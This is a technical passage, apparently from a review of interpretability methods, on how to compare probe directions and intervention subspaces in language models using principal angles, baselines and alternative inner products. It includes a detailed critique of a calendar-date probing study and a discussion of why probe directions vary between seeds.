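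Step 3 works because any unit vector in the first subspace equals Ua for some unit vector a, and any unit vector in the second equals Vb for some unit vector b. Their dot product is aᵀ(UᵀV)b, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of UᵀV.

For example, suppose one plane in three dimensions contains the first two axes, and another contains (0.71, 0.42, 0.57) and (0.71, −0.42, −0.57). The table of dot products has rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.42, −0.42), so no pair of basis vectors has a cosine above 0.71. But the singular values are 1 and 0.6, and the first is 1 because both planes contain the first axis. The angles are 0° and 53°, and the score is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

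### What random directions would give

A score of 0.68 is close to chance for two planes in three dimensions, since random pairs score 0.67 on average. To derive the baseline for single directions, we fix one unit vector and draw another uniformly from all directions in d dimensions. If we take the fixed vector as the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages by symmetry, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

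For two random subspaces of rank k, UᵀV has k² entries, each with an average square of 1/d. Their squares add up to k²/d on average, and dividing by k gives an expected score of k/d.

The table gives these values for d = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B. The typical angle is the one whose squared cosine equals the expected score.

| Rank | Expected score | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 88.8° |
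| 2 | 0.0009 | 88.3° |
| 4 | 0.0017 | 87.6° |
| 100 | 0.043 | 78.0° |

Unrelated directions should therefore be nearly orthogonal, so describing two directions that way gives little information. An angle of 84° also seems nearly orthogonal, but its cosine of 0.1 is almost five standard deviations from zero. Fewer than two in a million random directions would overlap that much.

When the ranks differ, the number of principal angles equals the smaller rank, and the expected average of the squared cosines is the larger rank divided by d. A single probe direction compared with a rank-100 subspace therefore has the same baseline as two rank-100 subspaces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters when comparing feature clusters from SAEs trained with different seeds. In GPT-2, the subspaces had ranks around 455 and scored 0.683, against a baseline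 of 0.592. In Pythia-6.9B, they had ranks around 114 and scored only 0.274, but the baseline was 0.029.

An overlap can also be hundreds of times the baseline without being unusual. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computed rank-4 subspaces for a model's persona in four subject domains and found an average overlap of 0.513 between domains, about 657 times the baseline of 4/5,120. The average was 0.801 for style subspaces and 0.455 for topic subspaces, so evidently many subspaces estimated from the same model's activations overlap hundreds of times more than random ones.

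### What a single score hides

If two rank-4 subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the squared cosines of their principal angles are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.25. Two rank-4 subspaces whose four principal angles are all 60° get the same score, because each squared cosine is 0.25.

These cases call for different experiments. In the first, the shared direction is an obvious candidate for what both methods found. Multiplying U by the first left singular vector of UᵀV recovers this direction, and an experiment can then ablate it or steer along it. In the second, no direction stands out, because every direction in one subspace has a quarter of its squared length in the other.

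Other summaries rank the two cases differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which compares rank-16 DAS subspaces for different tasks, averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.25 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The baseline for the average cosine isn't k/d and has to be simulated, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* did with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. At low rank, it is possible to list all the angles instead of summarizing them.

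### Why angle is not effect

Suppose a later component of the network computes r·h, where r is a unit vector that has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe direction u. Then r = 0.1u + 0.995q, where q is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Activations have a standard deviation of 20 along u and 1 along q, and the two projections are uncorrelated.

The variance of r·h is then 0.1² × 20² + 0.995² × 1² = 4 + 0.99 = 4.99. The probe direction accounts for about 80% of the variance the component reads, even though it lies 84° from r. Conversely, with a cosine of 0.9 but a standard deviation of only 0.1 along u, the probe direction would account for about 4%.

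The 80% is a share of all the variation that reaches the component, and most of it might have nothing to do with the concept. If activations vary along u mainly because texts differ in length, the component mainly gets information about length from u. The concept's contribution is r·Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses this concern when comparing what two attention heads read. It first projects the heads' weight matrices onto the principal components of the activations and scales each component by how much the activations vary along it, so directions with no variation don't affect the comparison.

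### Functions and displacements

Some vectors in this field, such as probe weights, are used to compute a number from an activation, while others, such as mean differences, are changes one could make to an activation. Rescaling a coordinate affects the two kinds in opposite ways, as Pahde and colleagues showed for probe weights and mean differences. If we multiply h₁ by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the model's behaviour stays the same, but the vectors change.

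| Kind | Examples | Effect on the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | Probe weights, gradients, SAE encoder weights | Shrinks tenfold |
| Displacement | Mean differences, steering vectors, SAE decoder vectors | Grows tenfold |

The linear function w = (1, 1) and the displacement v = (1, 1) have a cosine of 1. Multiplying the first activation coordinate by 10 changes them to (0.1, 1) and (10, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.20. Their dot product is still 2, because it measures how much the function's value changes when the activation moves by v. The dot product of a gradient and a mean difference is therefore meaningful in any coordinates, while their cosine depends on which coordinates are used.

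Even the cosine between two vectors of the same kind depends on how the coordinates are scaled. The functions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but after the same rescaling their cosine is −0.98. Lengths and angles depend on the choice of inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors of the same kind. The ordinary dot product is one choice, which treats a unit of every coordinate as equally important. A DAS direction also depends on this choice, because a swap uses u both as a function, to measure the projection, and as a displacement, to move the activation.

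Steering along a probe's weights treats a vector for reading activations as a displacement, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call a type mismatch in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the probe into a displacement that reaches the desired probe value with the least change in the output probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence. On Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model, dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe's weights directly. Adding a mean difference often worked well too, which makes sense because a mean difference is already a displacement.

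The mismatch can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with their patterns, the displacements that correspond to those weights. The probes predict whether a model will recover from an error. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. So even if a model's gradient matched such a probe's weights perfectly, the gradient's cosine with the mean difference would typically be only about 0.2 to 0.3.

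### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes an inner product based on meaning. It considers the final layer, where the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). The dot product of λ with γ("queen") − γ("king") is therefore the log-odds of "queen" over "king". If other male–female pairs have differences in the same direction, that direction acts as a probe for gender.

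Training doesn't determine the angles between such directions. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters the cosines. Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as with gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and separable concepts should be perpendicular. They also assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This leads to

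⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary.

Suppose the word vectors have variances of 9 and 1 along two uncorrelated coordinates, and two concepts have the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.8. The causal inner product divides the product of the first coordinates by 9, which gives 9/9 − 1 = 0, so the concepts are perpendicular under it. The matrix that defines this inner product, Cov(γ)⁻¹, also converts a function into a displacement. Multiplying (3, 1) by it gives (0.33, 1), and adding this to λ raises the first concept's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. Adding (3, 1) instead would raise the scores by 10 and 8.

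Park and colleagues compared the directions of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Under the causal inner product, most pairs were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. The ordinary inner product did almost as well in LLaMA-2, except that word frequency had a high cosine with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, it failed to separate related concepts from unrelated ones.

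*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality results in later work on hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. This objection also weakens the finding that most of the 27 concepts are nearly perpendicular, since random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The objection doesn't explain the high values for related concepts or the steering results, such as the change in the most likely continuation of "Long live the" from "king" to "queen" after adding the converted gender direction.

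The formula is not unique, because the requirement leaves d numbers free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for choosing them. The formula also covers only the final layer, whereas most probes use earlier ones. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) describes an inner product for displacements at any layer. It is given by G = JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the final one and H is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A small change δ in the activation changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀGδ. In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times this estimate. Under G, a displacement is long if it changes the output a lot. However, G differs from one activation to the next, so a single comparison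 requires averaging G over prompts.

### Weighting by the activation covariance

A simpler option for middle layers uses Σ, the covariance of the activations. For two functions w₁ and w₂, the covariance-weighted cosine is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

This is the correlation between the values w₁·h and w₂·h across inputs, so rescaling the coordinates doesn't change it. In the example with standard deviations of 20 and 1, the ordinary cosine is 0.1, but this correlation is 0.90. Its square is 0.80, the share of variance computed above.

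Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used this measure to predict how well truth probes trained on one kind of statement would work on another. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 98% of the variation in performance, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. They attribute the gap to low-variance directions, since the activations have 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to three models and 24 datasets. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The weighted cosine's figure dropped to 79% when mean differences replaced the logistic probes.

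That drop is unsurprising, because Σ is the right weighting for functions, while displacements need Σ⁻¹. To compare a gradient g with a mean difference Δμ, one can first convert the gradient into the displacement Σg. The weighted cosine then simplifies to

g·Δμ / √(gᵀΣg × ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ),

which equals the weighted cosine between the gradient and the least-squares probe Σ⁻¹Δμ. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the probe's ordinary cosines with the gradients (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) were misleading. The weighted cosines are 0 and 0.31, which correctly show that the concept shifts the average output only in the second case.

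Covariance weighting also has a serious weakness. If two properties z and s always agree in the data, a probe that uses only z and an output that uses only s have a weighted cosine of 1, even if the probe and output depend on perpendicular coordinates. The ordinary cosine is 0, which is the better measure here. Σ should therefore come from inputs on which the concept varies independently of the properties that usually accompany it, and both cosines are worth reporting.

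### Baselines that match the activations

Uniformly random directions are a lenient baseline for overlap, as they were for Lee and Heimersheim's steps in GPT-2. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) studied monkeys preparing and making arm movements, and used random subspaces drawn from the covariance of the neural data as their baseline. The preparation and movement subspaces overlapped less than these random ones, so high dimension alone doesn't explain why they were nearly orthogonal.

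We can apply this to a network by drawing k vectors from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, making them perpendicular and of unit length, and computing the score, about 1,000 times over. For single directions, the average squared cosine is roughly ∑ᵢλᵢ²/(∑ᵢλᵢ)², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The inverse of this ratio is the participation ratio, which takes the place of d in the uniform baseline.

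Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found a participation ratio of only 14.7 at the token where OLMo-3-7B decides whether to refuse a request. Random directions drawn from the activations there have a typical cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.02 for directions drawn uniformly in 2,304 dimensions. As a positive control, he projected moral directions onto a subspace built from other moral directions. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, 0.557. A low overlap at that token therefore isn't evidence that two concepts are unrelated, because the test missed concepts that are related.

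The covariance baseline becomes uninformative when a few coordinates hold most of the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance, so nearly all random draws pointed along it and the 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.995. To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, then recomputes both the directions and the baseline. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39. Such coordinates can also distort an observed cosine. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), unscaled cosines for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data was held out.

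The leading principal components are another baseline, because they may capture just as much as the chosen subspace. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how much of the activation difference between translations of the same maths problem lay in a subspace built to capture language. In Qwen2.5, a rank-100 subspace captured 74%, compared with 2.8% for a random one. But principal components computed without language labels also captured a substantial share, so most of the gap over the random subspace may not be specific to language.

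Random vectors drawn with covariance Σ resemble displacements, so they make a poor baseline for probe weights or gradients, which can be large along directions where activations hardly vary. A better baseline for a probe comes from refitting it many times with shuffled labels, and a better one for a gradient comes from gradients of unrelated outputs. Similarly, for mean differences, *SteerCheck* (2026) randomly flips the sign of the activation difference for each matched pair of inputs, then averages the results. This keeps the data and the method the same but breaks the link with the label, though the resulting directions can still partly align with the original.

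### What to report

A reader can judge an overlap only if the report includes the following.

- Whether each vector is a function or a displacement, and the coordinates and inner product used.
- Both ranks and all the principal angles, or a plot of them if there are many.
- The overlap score, next to the uniform baseline and the distribution of scores from at least 1,000 draws matched to the activation covariance.
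- The covariance-weighted cosine for single directions, with a description of the inputs used to estimate Σ.
- The overlap for a positive control, such as two concepts known to be related, at the same layer and position.
- An interval for the score, from resampling the inputs and refitting both subspaces each time.

The interval should be compared with the baseline, not with zero, because the score is an average of squares and is positive even for unrelated subspaces. With 1,000 random draws, the smallest reportable p-value is about 0.001. Resampling with replacement duplicates inputs, which lowers the rank of the sample and biases the participation ratio downward, so Reblitz-Richardson computes intervals from random subsets without duplicates.

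## A published comparison examined: calendar dates in language models

Fadnavis and colleagues compared a date probe with a subspace found by intervention, using questions such as how many days lie between 5 March and 10 June. To answer, a language model needs both dates and the gap between them. The probe read dates almost perfectly, yet its overlap with the subspace was no greater than chance. They conclude that the probe reads a direction the model doesn't compute with, but their measurements leave several other explanations open.

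### Design and main result

The main model was Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 coordinates per activation. Fadnavis and colleagues wrote 3,650 prompts, ten wordings for each day of the year, and trained a ridge probe to predict the day. Because 31 December is next to 1 January, the probe predicts a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of 2π × day/365. They chose the second layer based on how well the probe worked. On held-out prompts, the probe explained 98.1% of the variance.

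The researchers tested Gemma on another 332 prompts about the number of days between two dates, and it answered 42% of them correctly. They used 232 of these prompts to train a rank-4 subspace whose removal from the activations would damage performance as much as possible, then tested it on the other 100. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy from 42% to zero, while removing the probe's subspace lowered it by 0.6 points and removing random rank-4 subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average.

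The mean principal angle between the probe's subspace and the damage-trained subspace was 87.9°, compared with 87.6° for random subspaces. The squared cosines of the angles summed to 0.0056, compared with 0.0069 for random subspaces (standard deviation 0.0025). Results at ranks 2 and 6 were just as close to chance.

They also built a rank-4 subspace from the gradients of the model's loss on the correct answer. It lay 85.3° from the damage-trained subspace, which looks barely better than chance, and 88.9° from the probe. But one of the principal angles between the gradient and damage-trained subspaces is 79.6°. Its squared cosine alone is 0.033, nearly five times the total expected for all four angles between random subspaces. So the gradient and damage-trained subspaces partly align, and neither aligns with the probe.

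### Nine methods ranked by damage

The table ranks nine ways of choosing what to remove, with random subspaces for comparison. INLP is the repeated-probe method used in amnesic probing, and LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. Attribution patching selects attention heads rather than directions, so it has no angle.

| What they removed | Mean angle to damage-trained subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
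|---|---|---|
| LEACE, rank 4 | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| INLP, rank 4 | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| Random subspace, rank 4 | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Ridge probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Top 12 heads by attribution patching | – | 4.8 |
| Gradient subspace, rank 4 | 85.3° | 5.0 |
| Top 60 heads by attribution patching | – | 8.2 |
| Top 50 date-related SAE features | – | 11.5 |
| Top 4 principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Damage-trained subspace, rank 4 | 0° | 42.0 |

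Fadnavis and colleagues summarise the contrast as a ratio of 42 to 0.04, or 1,050. In two larger models, random removal did no measurable damage, so they divided by 10⁻⁸ and got ratios above 450,000. These ratios mainly reflect how close the denominator is to zero. They also report the difference, which is 42 to 51 points across the four models and is much easier to interpret.

Random subspaces are also a lenient control here. They removed about 4% of the activation's length, while the damage-trained subspace removed 19%. Principal components are a stricter control because activations vary most along them. Removing four of them, found without any information about the task, lowered performance by 18.5 points. Removing the damage-trained subspace lowered it by a little more than twice as much.

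The same figure of 18.5 points is reported for mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages. If the figure is right for both methods, removing the date's mean differences hurts the model. LEACE should remove the same linear information without this harm, which may therefore come from whatever else lies along the directions that mean projection removes.

### Other models, other tasks and an untrained network

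Damage training worked in every model they tried. Accuracy fell from 44% to zero in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. They give less evidence on angles, printing one for the smaller Qwen model (86.9° at rank 2, about a degree below the baseline) and leaving those for the two larger models to their data release.

The comparison also included two other tasks on Gemma 2 2B. On single-digit addition, damage training cut accuracy from 100% to 32%, while removing the probe's subspace had no effect. On moves along a number line, damage training cut accuracy from 20% to zero, while removing the probe's subspace raised it by 6 points. The angles were 88.1° and 88.4°. Both probes had an R² of 1.0, but the tasks had only 25 and 60 prompts. If the probes were fitted to those same prompts, a perfect score is weak evidence, because a linear fit in 2,304 coordinates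 can match almost any 60 labels.

Pythia 1.4B's developers released copies of the model saved throughout training. A probe on the untrained model, whose weights were random, already decoded the day of the year with an R² of 0.956. By the end of training, the R² had risen only to 0.998.

A random network can't be using dates, but it does give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which vector goes with which month. A probe that identifies only the month, and always predicts that month's average position on the circle, would get an R² of about (sin(π/12) ÷ (π/12))², or 0.977. Gemma's 0.981 is barely above this (though another split gave 0.989), so the score is weak evidence that Gemma represents anything about the calendar beyond the names of the months.

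### Three propositions and their assumptions

The first proposition explains why a probe and a damaging direction should differ. The best probe points along Σ⁻¹c, where c is the covariance between the activations and the label. If activations vary equally in all directions and independently of the gradient, the first-order effect of ablating a direction has its largest mean square along the top eigenvector of the gradient covariance. The two directions coincide only if Σ⁻¹c points along that eigenvector, and Fadnavis and colleagues argue that there is generally no reason for this to hold in a network.

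That shows the directions need not be identical, but the angle between them could still be 10° or 88°, for example. Training may also provide the missing reason, because it shapes the gradients of any model that uses the concept.

The first-order approximation, under which the effects of removing perpendicular directions add, fails badly for this subspace. Removing the four damage-trained directions one at a time raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.51 each, or 1.16 in total, but removing all four together raised it by 68.8. The gradient subspace isn't a clean test of the proposition either, because it was computed after subtracting the mean gradient, while the matrix in the proposition keeps the mean. The test could therefore miss a direction that pushes the answer the same way on every prompt.

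The second proposition gives the random baseline for angles, which is correct for subspaces drawn uniformly. But Gemma's activations are far from uniform. The variation between the 365 daily averages is concentrated in about 12 effective dimensions. To check whether this matters, the researchers whitened the coordinates and again found an overlap close to chance. However, they multiplied the probe's weights by Σ^(−1/2), which enlarges the weights along directions where activations hardly vary. The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to predict how probes transfer in effect multiplies the weights by Σ^(1/2), which shrinks them along those directions. The check therefore doesn't show what the covariance-weighted overlap would be.

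The third proposition connects angles to damage. Suppose the output depends on the activation only through one subspace, and the activation has the same variance σ² in every direction. Then removing some other subspace has a mean squared effect of at most

L²σ² × (the sum of cos²θᵢ),

where L is the steepest slope of the output and θᵢ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. A tiny overlap would then guarantee a tiny effect.

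The assumption of equal variance is the weak one, and the table shows what can happen when it fails. LEACE and the top principal components lie at almost the same angle to the damage-trained subspace, but removing the LEACE directions slightly improved accuracy, while removing the top components lowered it by 18.5 points. An average angle of 86.7° is around half a percent of full overlap, yet the accuracy loss was 44% of the full loss. (Accuracy isn't a mean squared effect, so this doesn't strictly refute the bound.) Large activations can make a small overlap matter, as in the earlier example where a cosine of 0.1 accounted for 80% of the variance. The claim that the model ignores the probe's direction therefore rests on the ablation, because the angle of 88° can't establish it alone.

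### What the damage-trained subspace holds

Fadnavis and colleagues must have trained their subspace to maximise the loss, so the pseudocode in their appendix, which minimises it, is almost certainly a mistake. They describe the training as maximisation in their table of notation, and their reported training runs end with losses such as −105. The loss is a negative log-probability, which can't be below zero, so the code must have minimised the negated loss.

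A subspace trained this way might contain dates, durations, or just something the model needs to produce any answer. The size of the damage suggests the last. An increase in loss of 69 multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 10⁻³⁰. A model missing only the date information could still output a plausible number, and even assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of only 12.5. In one control experiment, none of the outputs after the removal began with a number.

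Their account of the mechanism makes the damage look even more excessive. They identify attention heads that link dates about 30 or 61 days apart, and suggest that later layers turn this information into a duration. Removing the ten strongest of these heads raised the loss by 0.49. Removing the damage-trained subspace raised the loss 140 times as much, so that removal must do more than disable this circuit.

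Several checks count against general damage. Across the 240 prompts unrelated to dates, accuracy fell only on the 80 about what remains after some items are taken away, from 37.5% to 27.5%. Five restarts also gave rank-4 subspaces only 12° to 34° apart, so the subspace is not just a product of one training run.

These checks show that the subspace is stable and fairly specific to the duration prompts, but it may be specific to their wording. When Fadnavis and colleagues asked about durations in a different form, removing the subspace cut accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%, a much smaller drop than on the original wording. The SAE features closest to the subspace respond to the word "is", which comes right before the answer. But the subspace also aligns with the vectors for "January", "February" and "March", so it may well carry some information about dates.

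Attribution patching offers only modest support for the proposed circuit. Its top 60 heads, out of 208, included 14 of the 24 strongest date-linking heads, where chance would give about 7. But the rank correlation over all heads was 0.035. The largest effects were in the second-to-last layer, while the layer used for the angle comparison ranked near the bottom. The paper's explanation is that this early layer feeds all later ones. That explains why removal there can do damage, but not why one should look for the calculation there.

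### What the date probe measures

The probe learned the day of the year from prompts about a single date, but the task requires the gap between two dates. Fadnavis and colleagues tried other targets, including the month, season, quarter and day of the week, and all of them gave angles near chance. These targets are all positions in the calendar, so the comparison never included a probe for the duration the model has to produce.

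Probes for a relation between two things can behave differently. *H-Probes* (2026) removed a subspace that encodes distances within a hierarchy. This reduced accuracy on a set of school maths problems more than removing a random subspace of the same rank did, although results on a second benchmark were mixed.

The position of the edit may matter too. The implementation notes place it at the "pre-token position", which seems to mean the last token before the answer. At the second layer, later attention heads can still read the dates from earlier tokens, so removing date information from the last token might have no effect even if the model relies on the same directions at the date tokens. This would also explain why the features closest to the probe had an attribution of exactly zero, because a feature that detects month names wouldn't normally fire on "is".

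Ablating a probe's direction often leaves the concept readable elsewhere, so a loss of 0.6 points doesn't show that the model managed without information about the date. In *Beyond Accuracy*, new probes still identified the language of a prompt with over 99.7% accuracy after a language subspace was removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the edited activations before interpreting any ablation. The LEACE result is better evidence that the model can do without date information at this point in the network, but only if the eraser, which was fitted to single-date prompts, also works on prompts with two dates.

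Fadnavis and colleagues also show that a monitor built on such a probe can give a wrong reading of the model's state. That risk doesn't depend on which explanation of the angle is correct.

### Why the birth-year probe came closer

In the experiment by Emneby and colleagues, a ridge probe for birth years lay only 26° from the DAS direction. The two studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the angle.

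| | Calendar dates | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts | Day of the year | Year of birth |
| Model must answer with | Days between two dates | Decade of birth |
| Training of the other subspace | Remove it and maximise damage | Swap it between people |
| Choice of layer | Accuracy of the probe | Effect of the intervention |
| Ridge penalty λ | 1, fixed in advance | 10,000, chosen by intervention |
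| Penalty per example, λ/n | 0.0003 | 1.25 |

The date probe had almost no effective penalty. The daily averages have a mean variance of about 0.08 per coordinate, and the penalty added less than 1% to it. That is far below the range in which Sadeghi and Becker got their most accurate probes. The date probe also resembles an unpenalised birth-year probe in lying where activations are small. A rank-4 version removed 3.1% of the activation's length, less than the 4.1% removed by random subspaces.

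A heavier penalty might therefore change the probe a great deal, but probably wouldn't bring it near the damage-trained subspace. As the penalty grows, a probe turns toward the mean differences, and the mean-projection subspace was still 87.3° away. An intermediate penalty could do better than either extreme, as it did for birth years, but a drop from about 87° to 26° would be surprising. The choice of target and the damage training are more likely to explain most of the gap.

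In another calendar example, changing a probe's subspace does affect the model's answers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) fitted circular probes for weekdays and months after reducing the activations to their main principal components, which excludes directions with little variance. In early layers, replacing the value on the circle with that of another day or month had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole layer. So probes can sometimes find the form of a calendar concept that the model uses, although counting in weekdays or months is a simpler task than finding the number of days between two dates.

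### An experiment that would decide

A comparison of the two methods should use the same variable, prompts, layer and token position for both. For example, the base prompt could contain "from 5 March to 10 June", with a correct answer of 97 days, and the source prompt could contain "from 1 February to 20 June". If a subspace holds the second date, swapping its contents from the source into the base should change the answer to 107. One would train a DAS subspace on many such pairs, choosing the layer and position by the effect of the swap on validation prompts. One would use the same activations to fit probes for the second date over a wide range of penalties and to train a damage-based subspace of the same rank. A parallel comparison at the last token would use the duration as the variable for both the probe and the swaps.

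The possible outcomes point to different explanations:

- If the swaps work but the DAS subspace stays at the random baseline for every date probe, the conclusion of Fadnavis and colleagues holds for this variable.
- If the angle drops as the penalty grows, the original probe was too weakly regularised.
- If date probes lie close to the DAS subspace but both are far from the damage-trained one, the damage objective produced the original result.
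- If the duration probe matches its DAS subspace at the last token while the date probe doesn't, the original study probed for the wrong variable.

Another test, which needs no new training, is to set the four damage-trained coordinates to their average over the duration prompts instead of to zero. If accuracy then stays near 42%, the subspace mainly held something that all the prompts share. If the model still answers with numbers but gets them wrong, the subspace is much more likely to carry the dates or the duration.

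## Why the directions change with the seed

An angle of 88° between a probe and a subspace found by intervention means little if two runs of the same method also lie 80° apart. To check for this, researchers repeat an analysis with a new seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. A new seed can change any of three things:

- The probe, because its solver starts from different weights or trains on different examples.
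- The search for sensitive directions, because DAS and similar methods start from random directions and may end in different places.
- The model itself, because someone trains the whole network again from new random weights and then repeats the analysis.

These reruns differ for several reasons, and a single seed sometimes controls more than one of them. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of probes during a language model's pretraining, uses three seeds, each of which sets both the train–test split and the probe's starting weights. This is enough to measure how much accuracy varies overall, which was the aim, but it doesn't separate the effect of the split from the effect of the starting weights.

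### New starting weights for the probe

A linear probe with a ridge penalty has exactly one best set of weights, whether it uses the squared or the logistic loss. Both losses are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and the penalty ensures that there is only one. For ridge regression, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that gradient descent reaches these weights from any starting point. If two solver seeds still give different directions, either the probe has no penalty or its training stopped too soon.

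Without a penalty, gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training activations. The starting weights therefore never change in directions where the training activations have no variance. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) derives this for least squares, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends it to a broad range of losses. Suppose h₂ is zero in every training example and the data fix the first weight at 1. A probe that starts at (0, 0.5) ends at (1, 0.5), and one that starts at (0, −0.5) ends at (1, −0.5). The two probes make identical predictions on such data, but the cosine between their weights is only 0.6.

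In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 examples leave at least 3,096 directions in which training doesn't change the probe's weights from their random starting values. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.01, this random part of the weights has a length of about 0.56. If the learned part has a length of 1, probes trained with two different solver seeds would have a cosine similarity of only 0.76. Starting the weights at zero avoids the problem, because gradient descent then finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

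A penalty also removes the leftover weights, but slowly. Each step multiplies them by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. If both are 0.01, 82% of the leftover remains after 1,000 steps and 14% after 10,000. If training stops early, the probe's direction can therefore depend on the seed even when the best solution is unique. Gradient descent is also slow along directions with little variance, the same directions on which an unpenalised probe eventually puts large weights.

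An unpenalised logistic probe on separable data never finishes training, so the direction it returns depends partly on when the solver stops.

The covariance-weighted cosine shows whether two such probes differ in their scores. For (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) it is 1, because h₂ never varies. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%. But steering along (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) would push h₂ in opposite directions, so probes that give the same scores can still have different effects when used to intervene on the model.

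### New examples for the probe

Resampling the data changes the best solution itself, so a better solver wouldn't keep the directions from changing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each of its probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The least similar pair among the five had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples, so probes trained on separate samples would probably agree less.

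Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyze how fast this variation shrinks when the examples of a concept, such as striped textures, stay fixed and the number of random contrast images, N, grows. For logistic probes with a penalty, they prove that the variance of the weights, summed over all coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large, so ten times as many random images should cut it tenfold. For vectors of length one, the average cosine between two independent runs is 1 minus their summed variance, so a variance of 0.1 means an average cosine of 0.9.

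They then fitted 50 vectors at each of several values of N from 10 to 300, using image, text, tabular and image-text models. They describe the decline as roughly 1/N in every case, but the curves they fitted also include a constant that doesn't shrink as N grows. The table gives the curves for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50.

| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
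| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic probe | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Under a pure 1/N law, the values would fall by a factor of 30 between the last two columns. They fall by a factor of 21 for the mean difference, 7 for the logistic probe and only 1.6 for the support vector machine. More random images therefore helped very little in this range for the support vector machine, which is the default in the original TCAV software. Its solver is random, which may account for part of the constant. In a separate test on tabular data, changing the probe's starting weights made almost no difference, while a stronger penalty made the directions more stable.

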